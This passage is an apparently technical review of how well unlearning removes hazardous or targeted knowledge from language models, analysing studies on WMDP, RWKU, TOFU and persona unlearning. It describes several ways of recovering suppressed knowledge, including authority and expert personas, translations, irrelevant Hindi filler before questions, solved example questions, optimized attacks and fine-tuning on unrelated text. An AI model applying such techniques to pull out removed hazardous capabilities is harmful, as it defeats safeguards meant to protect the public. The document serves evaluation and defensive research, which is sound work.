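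The scoring is a bigger problem. Three small OpenAI models read each response and estimated what percentages were factual, non-factual and hallucinated. Their instructions defined factual as "objectively verifiable". Neither version of the study gave these judges the question or the correct answer, and the first version's instructions did not mention Harry Potter. A response that ignored the question and stated that London is the capital of England would therefore count as recall, as would one that repeated facts from the prompt. The judges agreed on their top two categories in 98% of cases, but that doesn't show they were measuring memory of the novels.

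The emotional result is ambiguous for the same reason. The judges rated 3.1% of the text factual, 4.4% hallucinated, and the remaining 92% or so subjective or unverifiable. A sympathetic reply to a personal story would fit that pattern whether or not the model remembered the books.

### The authority prompts contained more clues

Shah and Le treat their rewrites as changes of delivery that leave the content alone. Their own measurements suggest otherwise. They built a network of 1,296 characters, places, objects and events from the seven novels, linking those that appear in the same chapters. They then scored each prompt by the entities it names:

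score = Σ (mentions of entity n) · δ^(steps from n to the main entities)

Here the main entities come from the original prompts, and δ makes distant entities count for less. Authority prompts scored 9.3 times as high as direct prompts. Because the formula counts every mention, repeating the same names three times triples a prompt's score without adding any new connection.

In an invented example, a direct prompt asks for the name of Harry's owl. An authority version says that experts on Hogwarts, its gamekeeper Hagrid and the pupils Ron and Hermione all consider the owl important, and then asks for its name. If the second prompt gets more right answers, the reason may be the extra names rather than the appeal to experts. The names give the model more cues for recalling the answer, just as they would help a person who had half forgotten the story.

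The revised version of the study adds a second domain and a second unlearning method. Authority framing changed recall by between −5.3 and +18.3 points and raised it in 14 of 16 cases. If rises and falls were equally likely and the cases independent, at least 14 rises would occur about 0.2% of the time. The cases aren't independent, since they share models and prompts. Still, the authority prompts, taken as a whole, seem to raise this measure of recall.

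Authority prompts are difficult to interpret because they combine framing with named entities. In a regression that holds the entity score fixed, authority framing slightly lowers recall, with a coefficient of −0.27. This control is appropriate for testing whether framing alone restores knowledge, because the named entities are content. It would be less suitable for testing whether authority prompts are dangerous, since naming entities is arguably part of how they work, and holding them fixed removes some of the effect.

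However, the regression pools base and unlearned models, so it estimates one effect for both. A coefficient of −0.27 could be the average of a rise in the unlearned models and a larger fall in the base models. The coefficient therefore doesn't show whether authority framing works against unlearning.

The first version is also inconsistent about how the entity score relates to recall. It reports a strong positive correlation of 0.77, but its regression for factual responses gives the same score a coefficient of −0.79 (p = 0.065). For Llama-2-7B, a table shows one correlation rising from −0.02 before unlearning to 0.84 after, while the text describes a fall from 0.84 to −0.02. Whichever is right, the average correlation between the entity measures and behavior is positive in every base model. Models that had forgotten nothing apparently responded to the extra names too, so some of the authority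 effect probably isn't specific to unlearning.

The interaction, which is the unlearned models' gain from framing minus the base models' gain, would measure how much of the gain is specific to the unlearned models. Shah and Le ran the base models under the same set-up, but they do not tabulate those models' recall by framing, and figures in the revised appendix imply base scores that contradict one another. The unlearned models gained 9.7 points in the first version of the paper. The published numbers are consistent with an interaction of nearly 10 points, if the base models gained nothing, and with one of about zero, if they gained as much.

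### Role-play as one attack among nine

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, June 2024) is a benchmark that gives the model itself a persona in one of its attacks. Its targets for unlearning are 200 famous people. It has 13,131 questions about them and includes only questions that Llama-3-8B had answered correctly. Of these, 6,984 are attacks of nine kinds. In the role-play attack, the prompt tells the model to act as an expert, a historian or a scientist. The other eight add commands, hints or examples, or change the form, wording or language of the question.

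They report results for each attack only in a chart. In the text they single out four as effective: a command before the question, an encouraging phrase after it, a list of options, and a reversed question whose answer is the famous person. Role-play is not among them. Two of the four have an advantage over role-play, because a model can guess from a list of options and a reversed question supplies facts about the person. Role-play adds no facts, which makes it a cleaner test of framing and may also explain why it was less effective.

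This is weak evidence against personas in general. A historian is an odd choice of expert on a living pop singer, and most of the methods Jin and colleagues tested have no obvious connection to the speaker's identity. The exception steers the model's activations using the contrast between expert and novice prompts, so an expert persona may matter more for that method and for ELM, which trains on a similar contrast.

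The pooled results for all nine attacks do include base models, so the interaction can be calculated from them. Each score is the percentage of the expected answer's words that appeared in the model's reply in the right order. The trained methods in this table updated all the weights, and each model unlearned one person at a time.

| Model | Method | Plain questions | Attacks | Difference | Interaction |
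|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | gradient ascent | 31.6 | 46.7 | +15.1 | +13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | NPO | 21.0 | 24.8 | +3.8 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | refusal training | 13.4 | 22.8 | +9.4 | +8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | instruction only | 1.9 | 10.3 | +8.4 | +7.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini | none | 47.4 | 55.8 | +8.4 | – |
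| Phi-3 Mini | gradient ascent | 14.3 | 26.3 | +12.0 | +3.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | NPO | 16.9 | 27.3 | +10.4 | +2.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | refusal training | 46.6 | 55.4 | +8.8 | +0.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini | instruction only | 34.6 | 32.2 | −2.4 | −10.8 |

The attacks use different questions from the plain set, so a gap between one model's scores on the two sets reflects both framing and difficulty. Correcting for the base model matters little on Llama, where the base model scored about the same on both sets. On Phi-3, the attacks seem to recover 12 points from the gradient-ascent model, but the base model also scored 8.4 points higher on them, so the corrected gain is only 3.6 points.

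The share of the base model's score that remained after unlearning rose more clearly. The gradient-ascent version of Phi-3 kept 30% of that score on plain questions and 47% under attack.

In the rows labelled "instruction only", Jin and colleagues left the weights unchanged and told the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. On Llama, this gave the lowest score on both the plain questions and the attacks. So a model that still had all its knowledge resisted role-play and the eight other attacks better than any model trained to forget.

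Later work on this benchmark mostly still pools the attacks. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) follows a model through 200 rounds of unlearning but plots all nine attacks as one score. Pooling can hide a strong persona effect. If each attack had the same number of questions, and role-play raised the score on its own questions by 20 points while the other attacks had no effect, the pooled score would rise by only about 2 points.

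*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that finds the direction in a model's activations associated with a person, weakens it, and then trains the model to make the resulting change in behavior permanent. On the benchmark's questions about four pop stars, the average score fell from 74.2% to 36.2% on plain questions and from 53.9% to 28.1% under attack. The model kept about half its score in both cases, so there was little sign that the attacks recovered anything. The interaction is still +12 points, because the base model started with a much higher score on plain questions. With only four people tested, neither figure is strong evidence about the method in general.

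They also wrote their own role-framed prompts for a separate robustness test but did not report a score for them. They did report one for prompts that press the model to comply, for example by telling it to be factual and avoid generic replies. The base model revealed the forgotten person in 69.7% of these cases, and the unlearned model did so in 34.1%. When prompts only described the person, the base model's rate was the same, but the unlearned model's was 21.3%, about 13 points lower than with pressure. The two sets of prompts used different clues about the person, so pressure may not explain the whole difference, but an insistent tone is at least as promising to test as a job title.

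### When the persona is the target

Unlearning researchers have also tried to make a persona itself unavailable. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) worry that people can use role prompts to make a model flatter, deceive or harm, and that anyone with the weights can strip out filters added around the model. They want to change the weights so that the persona no longer appears even when a prompt asks for it. The model may still be able to describe a sycophant, but it should lose the habit of acting like one, so the method targets a behavior rather than the kind of knowledge WMDP measures.

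Their definition of success is strict. A persona p is inaccessible, with tolerance ε, if

E_p(θ; c, x) ≤ ε for every c in C(p) and every x in X(p)

Here θ is the weights, C(p) is the set of system prompts that request persona p, and X(p) is the set of questions that give the model a chance to show it. E_p is the average strength of the persona in the model's responses, from 0 to 1. A single prompt can refute the claim that a persona is inaccessible, but no finite test can establish it. The same is true of the claim that no framing restores a piece of hazardous knowledge.

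PersonaUnlearnBench, the test that goes with the definition, covers six models and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. An AI model wrote five instructions for training and five differently worded ones for the final test. The model was told to vary the test instructions, and the suggested forms included a terse order, a role and a policy statement. Combining the five test instructions with 50 questions not used in training gives 250 prompts per persona.

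Testing with held-out wording is better than testing with the phrases used in training, since a model might learn to resist only those. But five instructions are a small sample. Even if none of them worked, and they were independent random draws from all the instructions that request a persona, up to 45% of the rest could still work, at 95% confidence. The final score is also an average, while the definition requires success on every prompt. One edited model had an average forgetting score of 97.6 out of 100 for the evil persona, which would be possible even if the persona appeared at full strength in 6 of the 250 responses.

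#### Forgotten text, surviving persona

Li, Shi and colleagues first tried existing unlearning methods on an impolite Llama-3.1-8B, using short training runs. NPO made the model much less likely to reproduce its earlier rude answers. A measure of how much of an answer's ending the model could still predict correctly fell from 0.219 to 0.042, and the share of tokens it predicted correctly fell from 98% to 80%. Yet the forgetting score for the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5, where 100 means the persona has disappeared. The model had lost some specific insults but could still make up others.

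The same could be true of hazardous knowledge. A model might no longer reproduce the papers used in its unlearning training but still be able to explain their contents in other words. WMDP avoids this mistake because it doesn't measure text recovery, but many other unlearning benchmarks rely on that measure.

Two other methods produced the opposite error. Gradient ascent and RMU scored 73.7 and 75.0 for forgetting, but only 1.1 and 1.0 out of 100 for response quality. The judge, another language model, could assess the persona in only 19 of the 250 gradient-ascent responses and 3 of the RMU responses, and the forgetting score left out the rest. RMU's forgetting score is therefore based on 3 replies and is almost no evidence about the persona. A reader who saw it without the response rate would mistake it for a great success.

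These were short diagnostic runs, and with tuned settings both the collapse and the forgetting largely went away. After full training on the same persona, gradient ascent scored 3.8 and RMU 16.2, with response quality close to the original model's. NPO reached 49.0, but its results varied widely between personas on the same model, from 99.9 for apathy to 8.8 for hallucination, where the original model had scored 13.1.

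#### What happened under new prompts

Their own method, PACE, starts from a persona vector v like Anthropic's, computed from undesirable and desirable answers to the same questions. Training then minimizes

average of max(0, s_persona − s_desirable + m) + λ · (1 − cosine similarity)

where each s is how far the activation lies along v just before the model answers. The first term pushes the persona prompt's activation below the level of the desirable one by a margin m. The second keeps the rest of the activation pointing the same way as in the desirable case, so that the model still has a coherent answer to give.

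PACE did much better than the other methods on most personas. As a further check, Li, Shi and colleagues wrote new instructions and 50 new questions before seeing any model's output on them. The table gives forgetting scores for Llama-3.1-8B before and after PACE.

| Persona | Original, standard test | Original, new prompts | After PACE, standard test | After PACE, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
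| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 51.5 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 18.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 49.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The edited model's scores stayed high on the new prompts, but the original model's scores changed a great deal. For the hallucinating persona, the new prompts raised the original model's forgetting score from 13.1 to 51.5, even though it had forgotten nothing, because they were worse at eliciting hallucination. Someone who tested only the edited model would have missed this and might have taken its score of 99.5 as a sign that PACE worked even better on unfamiliar prompts.

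An active search for prompts worked better. An attacking model wrote five successive additions to each question, adjusting them after reading the replies, and the researchers kept the response that showed the persona most strongly. The forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, but stayed above 91 for the other three personas. Picking the worst of five responses lowers the score somewhat by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain drops of 20 points or more. These drops show how much testing with a fixed set of instructions can miss.

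A high forgetting score also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In one example, a user asks whether to spend an emergency fund on a medical bill, and the edited Llama declines to give personal advice and offers only general guidance. The judge gave this response 100 for forgetting impoliteness and 50 for quality. If a model evaded questions this way on a test of hazardous knowledge, it would look as if it lacked that knowledge.

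#### A change of manner can move a knowledge score

PACE's side effects are its most relevant results for WMDP. Unlearning impoliteness lowered Gemma-4-12B's MMLU score by 13.9 points, and unlearning hallucination raised Qwen3.5-9B's by 11.4 points, though neither procedure targeted academic knowledge. The drop could be damage to the model, but the rise is hard to explain as learning, since the training consisted of 400 pairs of conversations about everyday and technical situations. Qwen probably already contained the knowledge needed for many of the additional correct answers but failed to give them when the test was worded normally.

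If so, a change in a model's behavior can move its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test by more than 10 points without a comparable change in what it knows. Some of the drop in WMDP scores after unlearning could also come from a change in behavior.

Persona unlearning also complicates the use of personas as a test. A developer could in principle stop a model from taking on the role of a virologist without removing its knowledge of virology. An expert persona would then fail to raise the WMDP score, and the tester might conclude that the knowledge was gone. To rule this out, the tester could check that the model still takes on the role when answering harmless questions.

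### The missing test on WMDP

No published study appears to have compared how expert personas affect unlearned models and their base models on WMDP. The evidence about persuasion comes from work on unlearning Harry Potter, the role-play results concern celebrities, and the persona benchmark measures manners and honesty. Shah and Le warn that someone who claims to be a chemistry teacher might get a dangerous answer out of an unlearned model, but they did not test this.

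The experiment would need little compute. Results for both RMU and ELM on Zephyr-7B are already published, so a tester could compare those two versions with the base model. Six framings would be enough for a start: the standard template, a virologist, an expert in an unrelated field, a novice, a user who claims to be a virologist, and a neutral passage of the same length. With 1,273 biology questions, three models and six framings, this comes to 22,914 multiple-choice answers, each requiring little more computation than processing the question.

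Comparing RMU and ELM would be especially informative because a persona should affect them differently. An expert persona directly opposes ELM's training and might restore part of the score. It should do less against RMU, which scrambles the activations on hazardous text whoever is speaking, unless the added words happen to stop the model from treating the question as hazardous text. If the neutral passage worked as well as the virologist persona, that would suggest the added words were having this effect.

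Testing both a virologist persona and a user who claims to be a virologist would separate two mechanisms that people often lump together. RMU and ELM do not train the model to judge whether a request is legitimate, so a claimed profession has no obvious reason to help beyond the technical words it introduces. A model trained to refuse, however, may learn to refuse some people and not others. Testers should therefore include at least one refusal-trained model before concluding that claimed identities don't matter.

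The hardest part to supply is a model that never learned the hazardous material. An easier trial could use TOFU, a benchmark built around 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on facts about these authors and then try to make it forget some of those facts. The original model, before that training, never encountered the authors, so it is an ideal comparison. Prompting both models to act as a literary scholar could then show whether the unlearned model recovers facts that the original can't produce. This would not show how RMU behaves on virology, but it would measure how much an expert persona raises scores when there is nothing to recover.

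Testing personas is useful for hosted models because it measures how much a sentence about virologists changes the answers users get. Further training can restore a lost WMDP score and is a much stronger attack than a persona, but only for someone who has the weights. Researchers who find a persona that works could publish the size of the effect and the type of role, and share the exact wording only with the model's developer.

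## Other rewordings tried on unlearned models

WMDP still lacks a full persona test, but several teams have given unlearned models its questions translated, rewritten as poems, stripped of technical terms or preceded by irrelevant text. Some of these changes raised scores a great deal, but part of the rise came from models answering more questions rather than answering them better.

### More answers or better answers

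Doshi and Stickland (2024) ran one of the first broad tests in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* They applied LLMU and RMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two small and now old models. Some runs targeted WMDP's hazardous material, while others targeted biology in general, with Wikipedia articles as the text to forget and MMLU's biology subjects as the test.

They then tried about 40 changes to the prompt. Some put five solved questions from an unrelated subject, such as law, before the real one. Others added filler text, turned the question into a conversation or a poem, replaced jargon with everyday words, or translated the question and its options into one of 11 languages. Even their plain version left out the standard template's subject name, because naming the subject made the models less likely to answer.

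Their headline result is a more than tenfold rise in accuracy. After LLMU, Llama scored 3.0% on WMDP's biology questions in English and 37.4% in Hindi. But 3.0% is far below the 25% that guessing would give. A score that low can mean that a model is avoiding right answers it recognizes, but this model mostly wasn't choosing an answer at all. Doshi and Stickland required it to write one of the four letters, and they counted anything else as wrong. The score is therefore a product:

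score = response rate × accuracy when answered

English: 3.0% ≈ 5% × 59%

Hindi: 37.4% ≈ 77% × 49%

The response rate rose about fifteenfold, while accuracy on the answered questions fell. The whole of the tenfold rise comes from the response rate.

The fall from 59% to 49% doesn't show that the model knew less in Hindi. If the test used all 1,273 questions, the model answered only about 64 of them in English, so the 59% has a standard error of about 6 points. Those questions were also not a random sample, and may have been easier than the rest or less like the text LLMU had trained the model to avoid.

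For a fairer comparison, the last column of this table gives the model 25% credit, the value of a guess, for each question it left unanswered. All figures are percentages, before and after the most effective change Doshi and Stickland found.

| Test | Model | Most effective change | Score | Response rate | Accuracy when answered | Score with guesses credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Llama, LLMU | Hindi translation | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59.4 → 48.6 | 26.7 → 43.2 |
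| WMDP biology | Zephyr, LLMU | jargon removed | 18.5 → 22.0 | 27 → 36 | 68.9 → 60.5 | 36.8 → 37.9 |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr, RMU | five law questions first | 14.6 → 27.4 | 37 → 78 | 39.1 → 35.0 | 30.3 → 32.8 |
| WMDP cyber | Llama, LLMU | Farsi translation | 1.0 → 17.8 | 2 → 38 | 51.4 → 46.8 | 25.5 → 33.3 |
| WMDP cyber | Zephyr, RMU | five law questions first | 10.6 → 24.1 | 27 → 65 | 39.8 → 37.3 | 28.9 → 32.9 |
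| General biology | Llama, LLMU | five chemistry questions first | 11.7 → 39.6 | 20 → 62 | 57.2 → 64.3 | 31.6 → 49.2 |
| General biology | Llama, RMU | five jurisprudence questions first | 13.6 → 37.6 | 40 → 89 | 34.2 → 42.4 | 28.7 → 40.4 |

With guesses credited, the tenfold rise becomes a smaller but still substantial one, from 27% to 43%. The base model scored 71.0% in English, so the unlearned model's above-chance score rose from about 4% to about 40% of the base model's English level. Doshi and Stickland don't report the base model's Hindi score, so the interaction is unknown. It is probably larger than 16 points, because models of this kind usually do worse in Hindi than in English.

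Other gains nearly vanish. The largest reported relative increase, 1,750%, took Llama's cybersecurity score from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing. For Zephyr with RMU, the biology score almost doubled, but the corrected rise is 2.5 points, about what luck alone could produce when a tester reports the best of 40 prompts. The general biology results are stronger because accuracy on the answered questions also rose. Adding a few solved questions about chemistry or jurisprudence to the prompt seems to have restored some real knowledge there.

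The low response rates resulted partly from the experiment's design. Doshi and Stickland adjusted each method until the model scored below 20% on the material to be forgotten. A model that had lost the knowledge and guessed on every question would have failed that requirement, so the requirement favored models that didn't answer. For Zephyr with RMU on WMDP, they instead used the weights that Li and colleagues had released.

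On WMDP, no rewording worked on Llama with RMU by Doshi and Stickland's standard, which required 35% accuracy on the answered questions. After they trained it for 1,000 steps on web pages unrelated to the test, its biology score rose to 72.0%, compared with 71.0% before unlearning. The same training brought all four WMDP models to within a point of their original scores, or slightly above them, in both biology and cybersecurity. The web pages can hardly have taught the models that much virology, so the knowledge must have survived in some form. The failure of some 40 rewordings would have been bad evidence that Llama with RMU had lost its knowledge. Doshi and Stickland conclude that both methods teach a model to filter out harmful questions instead of removing what it knows.

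### Irrelevant text in front of the question

A model with a low response rate could still contain the knowledge but write something other than the answer. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by scoring WMDP's biology questions in three ways: by what the model wrote, by which of the four answer letters it gave the highest probability, and by whether a linear probe could recover the right answer from its activations. The paper covered eight unlearning methods and models from three families.

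The released RMU version of Zephyr wrote a valid letter for only 37% of the questions. It scored 14.3% on its written answers and 30.2% when scored by its most probable letter. The most probable letter was right 38.9% of the time on the questions it answered and 25.2% of the time on the others, which is chance, so letter scoring found no hidden knowledge on the unanswered questions.

This also supports the warning about unrepresentative questions, since the RMU model did much better on the questions it answered than it would have done on the rest. It supports crediting guesses too, because adding 25% of the unanswered 63% to the written score gives 30.1%, almost exactly the score by letter.

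ELM, by contrast, wrote a valid letter about 90% of the time but scored only 30.2% by letter. When Jang and colleagues put irrelevant Hindi text before the English question, the score rose to 57.3% by written answers and 57.1% by letter, against 66.5% for the base model. That is nearly 80% of the base model's above-chance knowledge. The probes also found answers that they had missed without the Hindi text. In separate runs on five ELM models, the same change raised each model's letter score by 18 to 25 points.

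The RMU model's score barely changed, from 30.2% to 30.7%. The model is a rough control for the ELM result because both models came from Zephyr and started near chance. If the Hindi text only made models better at taking tests, the RMU model should have improved too, unless RMU had left it too damaged to benefit.

The Hindi text had nothing to do with biology, expertise or the person asking, so recovery doesn't have to come from what a prompt means. English and Latin filler raised the same ELM model's score to about 40%, so an expert persona that raised it from 30% to 40% would have done no better than irrelevant text.

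The cause of the Hindi effect is unclear. Translating the questions themselves into Hindi left ELM at 29%, so the language alone doesn't explain it. Jang and colleagues suggest looking at how the model splits text into word pieces. Hindi usually splits into more pieces than English in models like these, so the Hindi passage may also have worked because it was longer.

They describe RMU as robust removal, but that conclusion is too strong. They tested the same released RMU weights as Doshi and Stickland. The rewordings recovered almost nothing from those weights, and the probes found nothing meaningful. But training on unrelated web pages raised the biology score to 65.7%, within a point of the base model, so RMU had made the knowledge inaccessible to these prompts and probes without destroying it.

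### The worst case and the harmless questions nearby

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027; first posted in August 2026) extends WMDP into a benchmark called WMDP++. Alongside the usual score, WMDP++ reports the highest score a model reaches under three automated attacks and its score on 100 harmless questions per field that are closely related to the hazardous ones. The table gives the biology results for Llama-3-8B in percentages. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting step to interfere less with what the model should keep.

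| Method | Asked directly | Highest under attack | Harmless nearby questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69.1 | – | 100 | 60.1 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 | 40.2 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 | 53.9 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 | 49.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 | 37.1 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 38 | 53.8 |

RMU and SimNPO look equally successful when the unlearned models are asked directly. Under attack, the SimNPO model recovers most of the capability it seemed to have lost, while the RMU model stays near chance.

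SimNPO's 60% comes from one attack, an optimized search that needs access to the model's weights. The other two attacks use only prompts and conversation, and both left SimNPO at about 25%. On this evidence, a company that hosts a SimNPO model faces little more risk from its users than one that hosts an RMU model. The difference would matter if the company released the weights. Prompt attacks can still succeed, though. On Zephyr, a conversational attack raised ELM from 26.6% to 54.1%, more than the optimized search did.

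RMU made Llama resistant to attack, but it also lowered the model's score on the harmless nearby questions from 100% to 26% and its MMLU score by 20 points. A model that can no longer answer questions about biology will also resist attempts to extract hazardous biology, so its low score under attack is weak evidence of how precisely RMU works. The released RMU version of Zephyr kept more of its harmless knowledge, scoring 47% on the nearby questions and 36.4% under attack.

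GPT-5.2 wrote the nearby questions to be at doctoral level, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. Llama got all 100 of the biology questions right before unlearning, although it scored only 75% on MMLU's high school and college biology. Perhaps the wrong options are easy to spot. If so, the fall to 26% still shows damage but exaggerates how much harmless expertise the model lost.

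#### When every answer is the same letter

Some of the scores near chance are identical. SimNPO on Llama scored 24.67% under both conversational attacks. It scored the same when Diamant and colleagues placed solved questions before the real one, whichever of three sources those questions came from. RMU scored 24.67% with two of the three sources. Independent guessing would scatter such scores by about 1.2 points. By far the most likely explanation is that these models favored one letter for every question, and that this letter is the correct answer to 24.67% of them.

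Such a model isn't really answering, but letter scoring hides the missing responses that Doshi and Stickland encountered. SimNPO rose from 24.67% to 60.1% once the optimized attack broke the pattern.

Shuffling the answer options would help expose this, but none of the experiments in this section is reported to have done so for unlearned models, so the effect of answer order on their scores is largely unknown. Until somebody measures it, testers could at least publish how often a model chose each letter.

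#### Harmless questions as a framing

The solved questions had a very different effect on ELM. On Zephyr, they raised ELM's biology score less when they were closer to the hazardous material. The score rose from 26.6% to 39.7% with hazardous questions from the test itself, to 47.1% with the harmless nearby questions, and to 55.8% with ordinary biology questions from MMLU. This may explain why Jang and colleagues, who used hazardous questions as their examples, found them ineffective.

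Here the base model's results are available too. The MMLU questions lowered its score slightly, from 65.9% to 63.6%, so the interaction is

(55.8 − 26.6) − (63.6 − 65.9) ≈ 31 points

This is some of the clearest evidence that unlearning can change how a model responds to framing. On Llama, ELM's interaction was only about 7 points, and the other methods showed no gain.

ELM's apparent damage also depended on the framing. The Zephyr version answered 28% of the harmless nearby questions when asked directly, but 93% when similar questions came first, so most of that harmless knowledge had survived as well. A low score can understate what a model still knows, whether unlearning was meant to preserve that knowledge or remove it.

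The benchmark's "highest under attack" figure excludes scores on questions asked directly, so it can understate a model's worst case. SimNPO on Zephyr scored 45.6% when asked directly but 41.4% under the most effective attack.

### Changing the form of the question

The same fact can appear in a plain question, a sentence with a blank, or a list of options. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested whether forgetting carries over from one form to another. Their benchmark covers 200 famous people in four forms. One form makes the model spell its answer character by character, so it can't use the exact word pieces that unlearning suppressed. They measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

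The table shows how far that probability fell in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a percentage of its original value. The first number in each pair is for the people to be forgotten, and the second is for knowledge the model should have kept.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58.1 / 48.1 | 34.0 / 29.1 | 5.7 / 5.3 | 19.2 / 13.9 |
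| Gradient ascent | 42.5 / 8.4 | 49.0 / 21.0 | 20.0 / 8.3 | 14.6 / 4.2 |
| NPO | 46.8 / 6.4 | 53.4 / 21.3 | 19.6 / 6.9 | 17.3 / 5.3 |

Refusal training looks effective on plain questions, which resemble its training examples, but has almost no effect in multiple choice, where accuracy fell by 5.7%. Because guessing gets about 25% of answers right, even complete forgetting would have lowered accuracy by only about 65%.

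On plain questions, refusal training also lowered the probability of answers the model should have kept, by almost as much as it did for answers the model should have forgotten. The model seems to have learned mainly to decline plain questions about anyone. Gradient ascent and NPO were more selective, but their effect also shrank when the answer was a letter instead of a name.

Ye and colleagues propose a method that makes the model process one concept as if it were another, so that it answers a question about Stephen King using what it learned about Donald Trump. The method was designed to work across all forms of question, but it cut the probability by 71.5% on plain questions and by only 24.5% in multiple choice.

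For methods like these, a multiple-choice test such as WMDP is the more demanding one, but multiple choice isn't the strictest format in general. In a 2026 experiment on invented authors, discussed below, multiple-choice prompts recovered less than any other kind.

### Small changes to the benchmark

Some changes are too minor to call attacks. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The right answer stayed where it was, and the new option was usually absurd. The base model's accuracy generally rose, as expected when a wrong option becomes easier to rule out, but the RMU model's accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28%, to near chance.

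The unlearned model still had the knowledge to answer these questions, because it answered many more of them before the change. A single word associated with the forbidden subject was enough to disrupt it. The persona "You are a virologist" also contains such a word, so under RMU it might lower the score by triggering the suppression.

Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier in the first version of Liu and colleagues' prompt-garbling system depended on the standard template's opening line, which named the subject. MMLU subjects often had "college" in their names, and WMDP subjects did not. With the line removed, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance. A developer who tested only the standard template would have seen nearly perfect results.

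Another rewording combined two questions about invented authors, one who was supposed to be forgotten and one who was supposed to be remembered. A model trained to refuse declined to answer either question, while the classifier system answered both. Each had done well when the questions were asked separately.

Thaker and colleagues accept the objection that all tests of language models are brittle, but argue that brittleness matters more for unlearned models. If an unlearned model's score varies with the wording, one of the wordings may elicit what the developer promised to remove. The same variation in a chatbot's score on an ordinary exam just leads users to distrust small differences on a leaderboard. Their experiment with the virus name gives a better reason for concern, because it showed that unlearning itself made the model more fragile than its base model.

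### Translations and paraphrases

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, ran the largest study of language so far, with 174 combinations of language and script and 25 kinds of paraphrase. They taught models facts about invented people, made them forget those facts in one language, and then asked in others. Because the facts were invented, they could also train a never-taught model for each case. They report the access left after unlearning as

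R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_F − p_O)

where p is the probability of the right answer in the unlearned model (U), the never-taught model (O) and the model before unlearning (F). A value of 0 means that the unlearned model looks as if it had never learned the fact, and a value of 1 means that nothing has changed.

RMU removed essentially all access in the language used for unlearning. When both the question and the answer were in another language, it removed 63.5% of the access on average, and in the worst language about three-quarters remained. These percentages make the remaining access look larger than it was, because the models had learned little in the other languages. Across the three model families, training raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in the language of instruction but by only 0.09 in the others.

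Changing the script had a more striking effect. Skow and colleagues made a model forget facts using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. For one question, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. It fell only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question, with the same expected answer, was in ordinary Hindi script.

Rewording a question within English also changed the results. After unlearning, the model assigned the right answer a probability of 0.827 when one request began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when the same question was reordered. Paraphrases that changed a modal verb left the supposedly unlearned knowledge most accessible in all three model families.

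Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, seem to have found the opposite. They translated 40 questions about two invented authors into seven languages and tested four unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B on them. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. In English, eight kinds of strategic prompt, including role-play and appeals to authority, had average leak rates of 72.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

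Both figures are somewhat misleading. For the translations, a reply counted as a leak if it shared enough words with the reference answer. The leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Japanese would share almost no words with them and would be counted as forgotten. The German rate was the same for all four unlearning methods, which suggests that something about four particular questions, such as a shared name, caused the overlap. The base model may also have been unable to answer in some of these languages, in which case there was nothing to leak.

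A judge model scored the replies to the English prompts, and any score above 0.2 out of 1 counted as a leak. A human who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. One reply scored 0.739 even though it said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. A never-taught model that invented a plausible biography might therefore have a high leak rate too, but Gupta and colleagues didn't score one this way.

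The results also do not show that strategic wording made much difference. Prompts that simply asked for the full answer had leak rates of 77.5% to 82.5%, about as high as role-play. Multiple-choice prompts had the lowest rates, at 45% to 70%. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing the translated and English figures directly, because the figures come from different measures.

Single examples are also weak evidence, because they show that a leak can happen but not how often. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that answered a WMDP biology question with meaningless characters in English but revealed the knowledge in Spanish.

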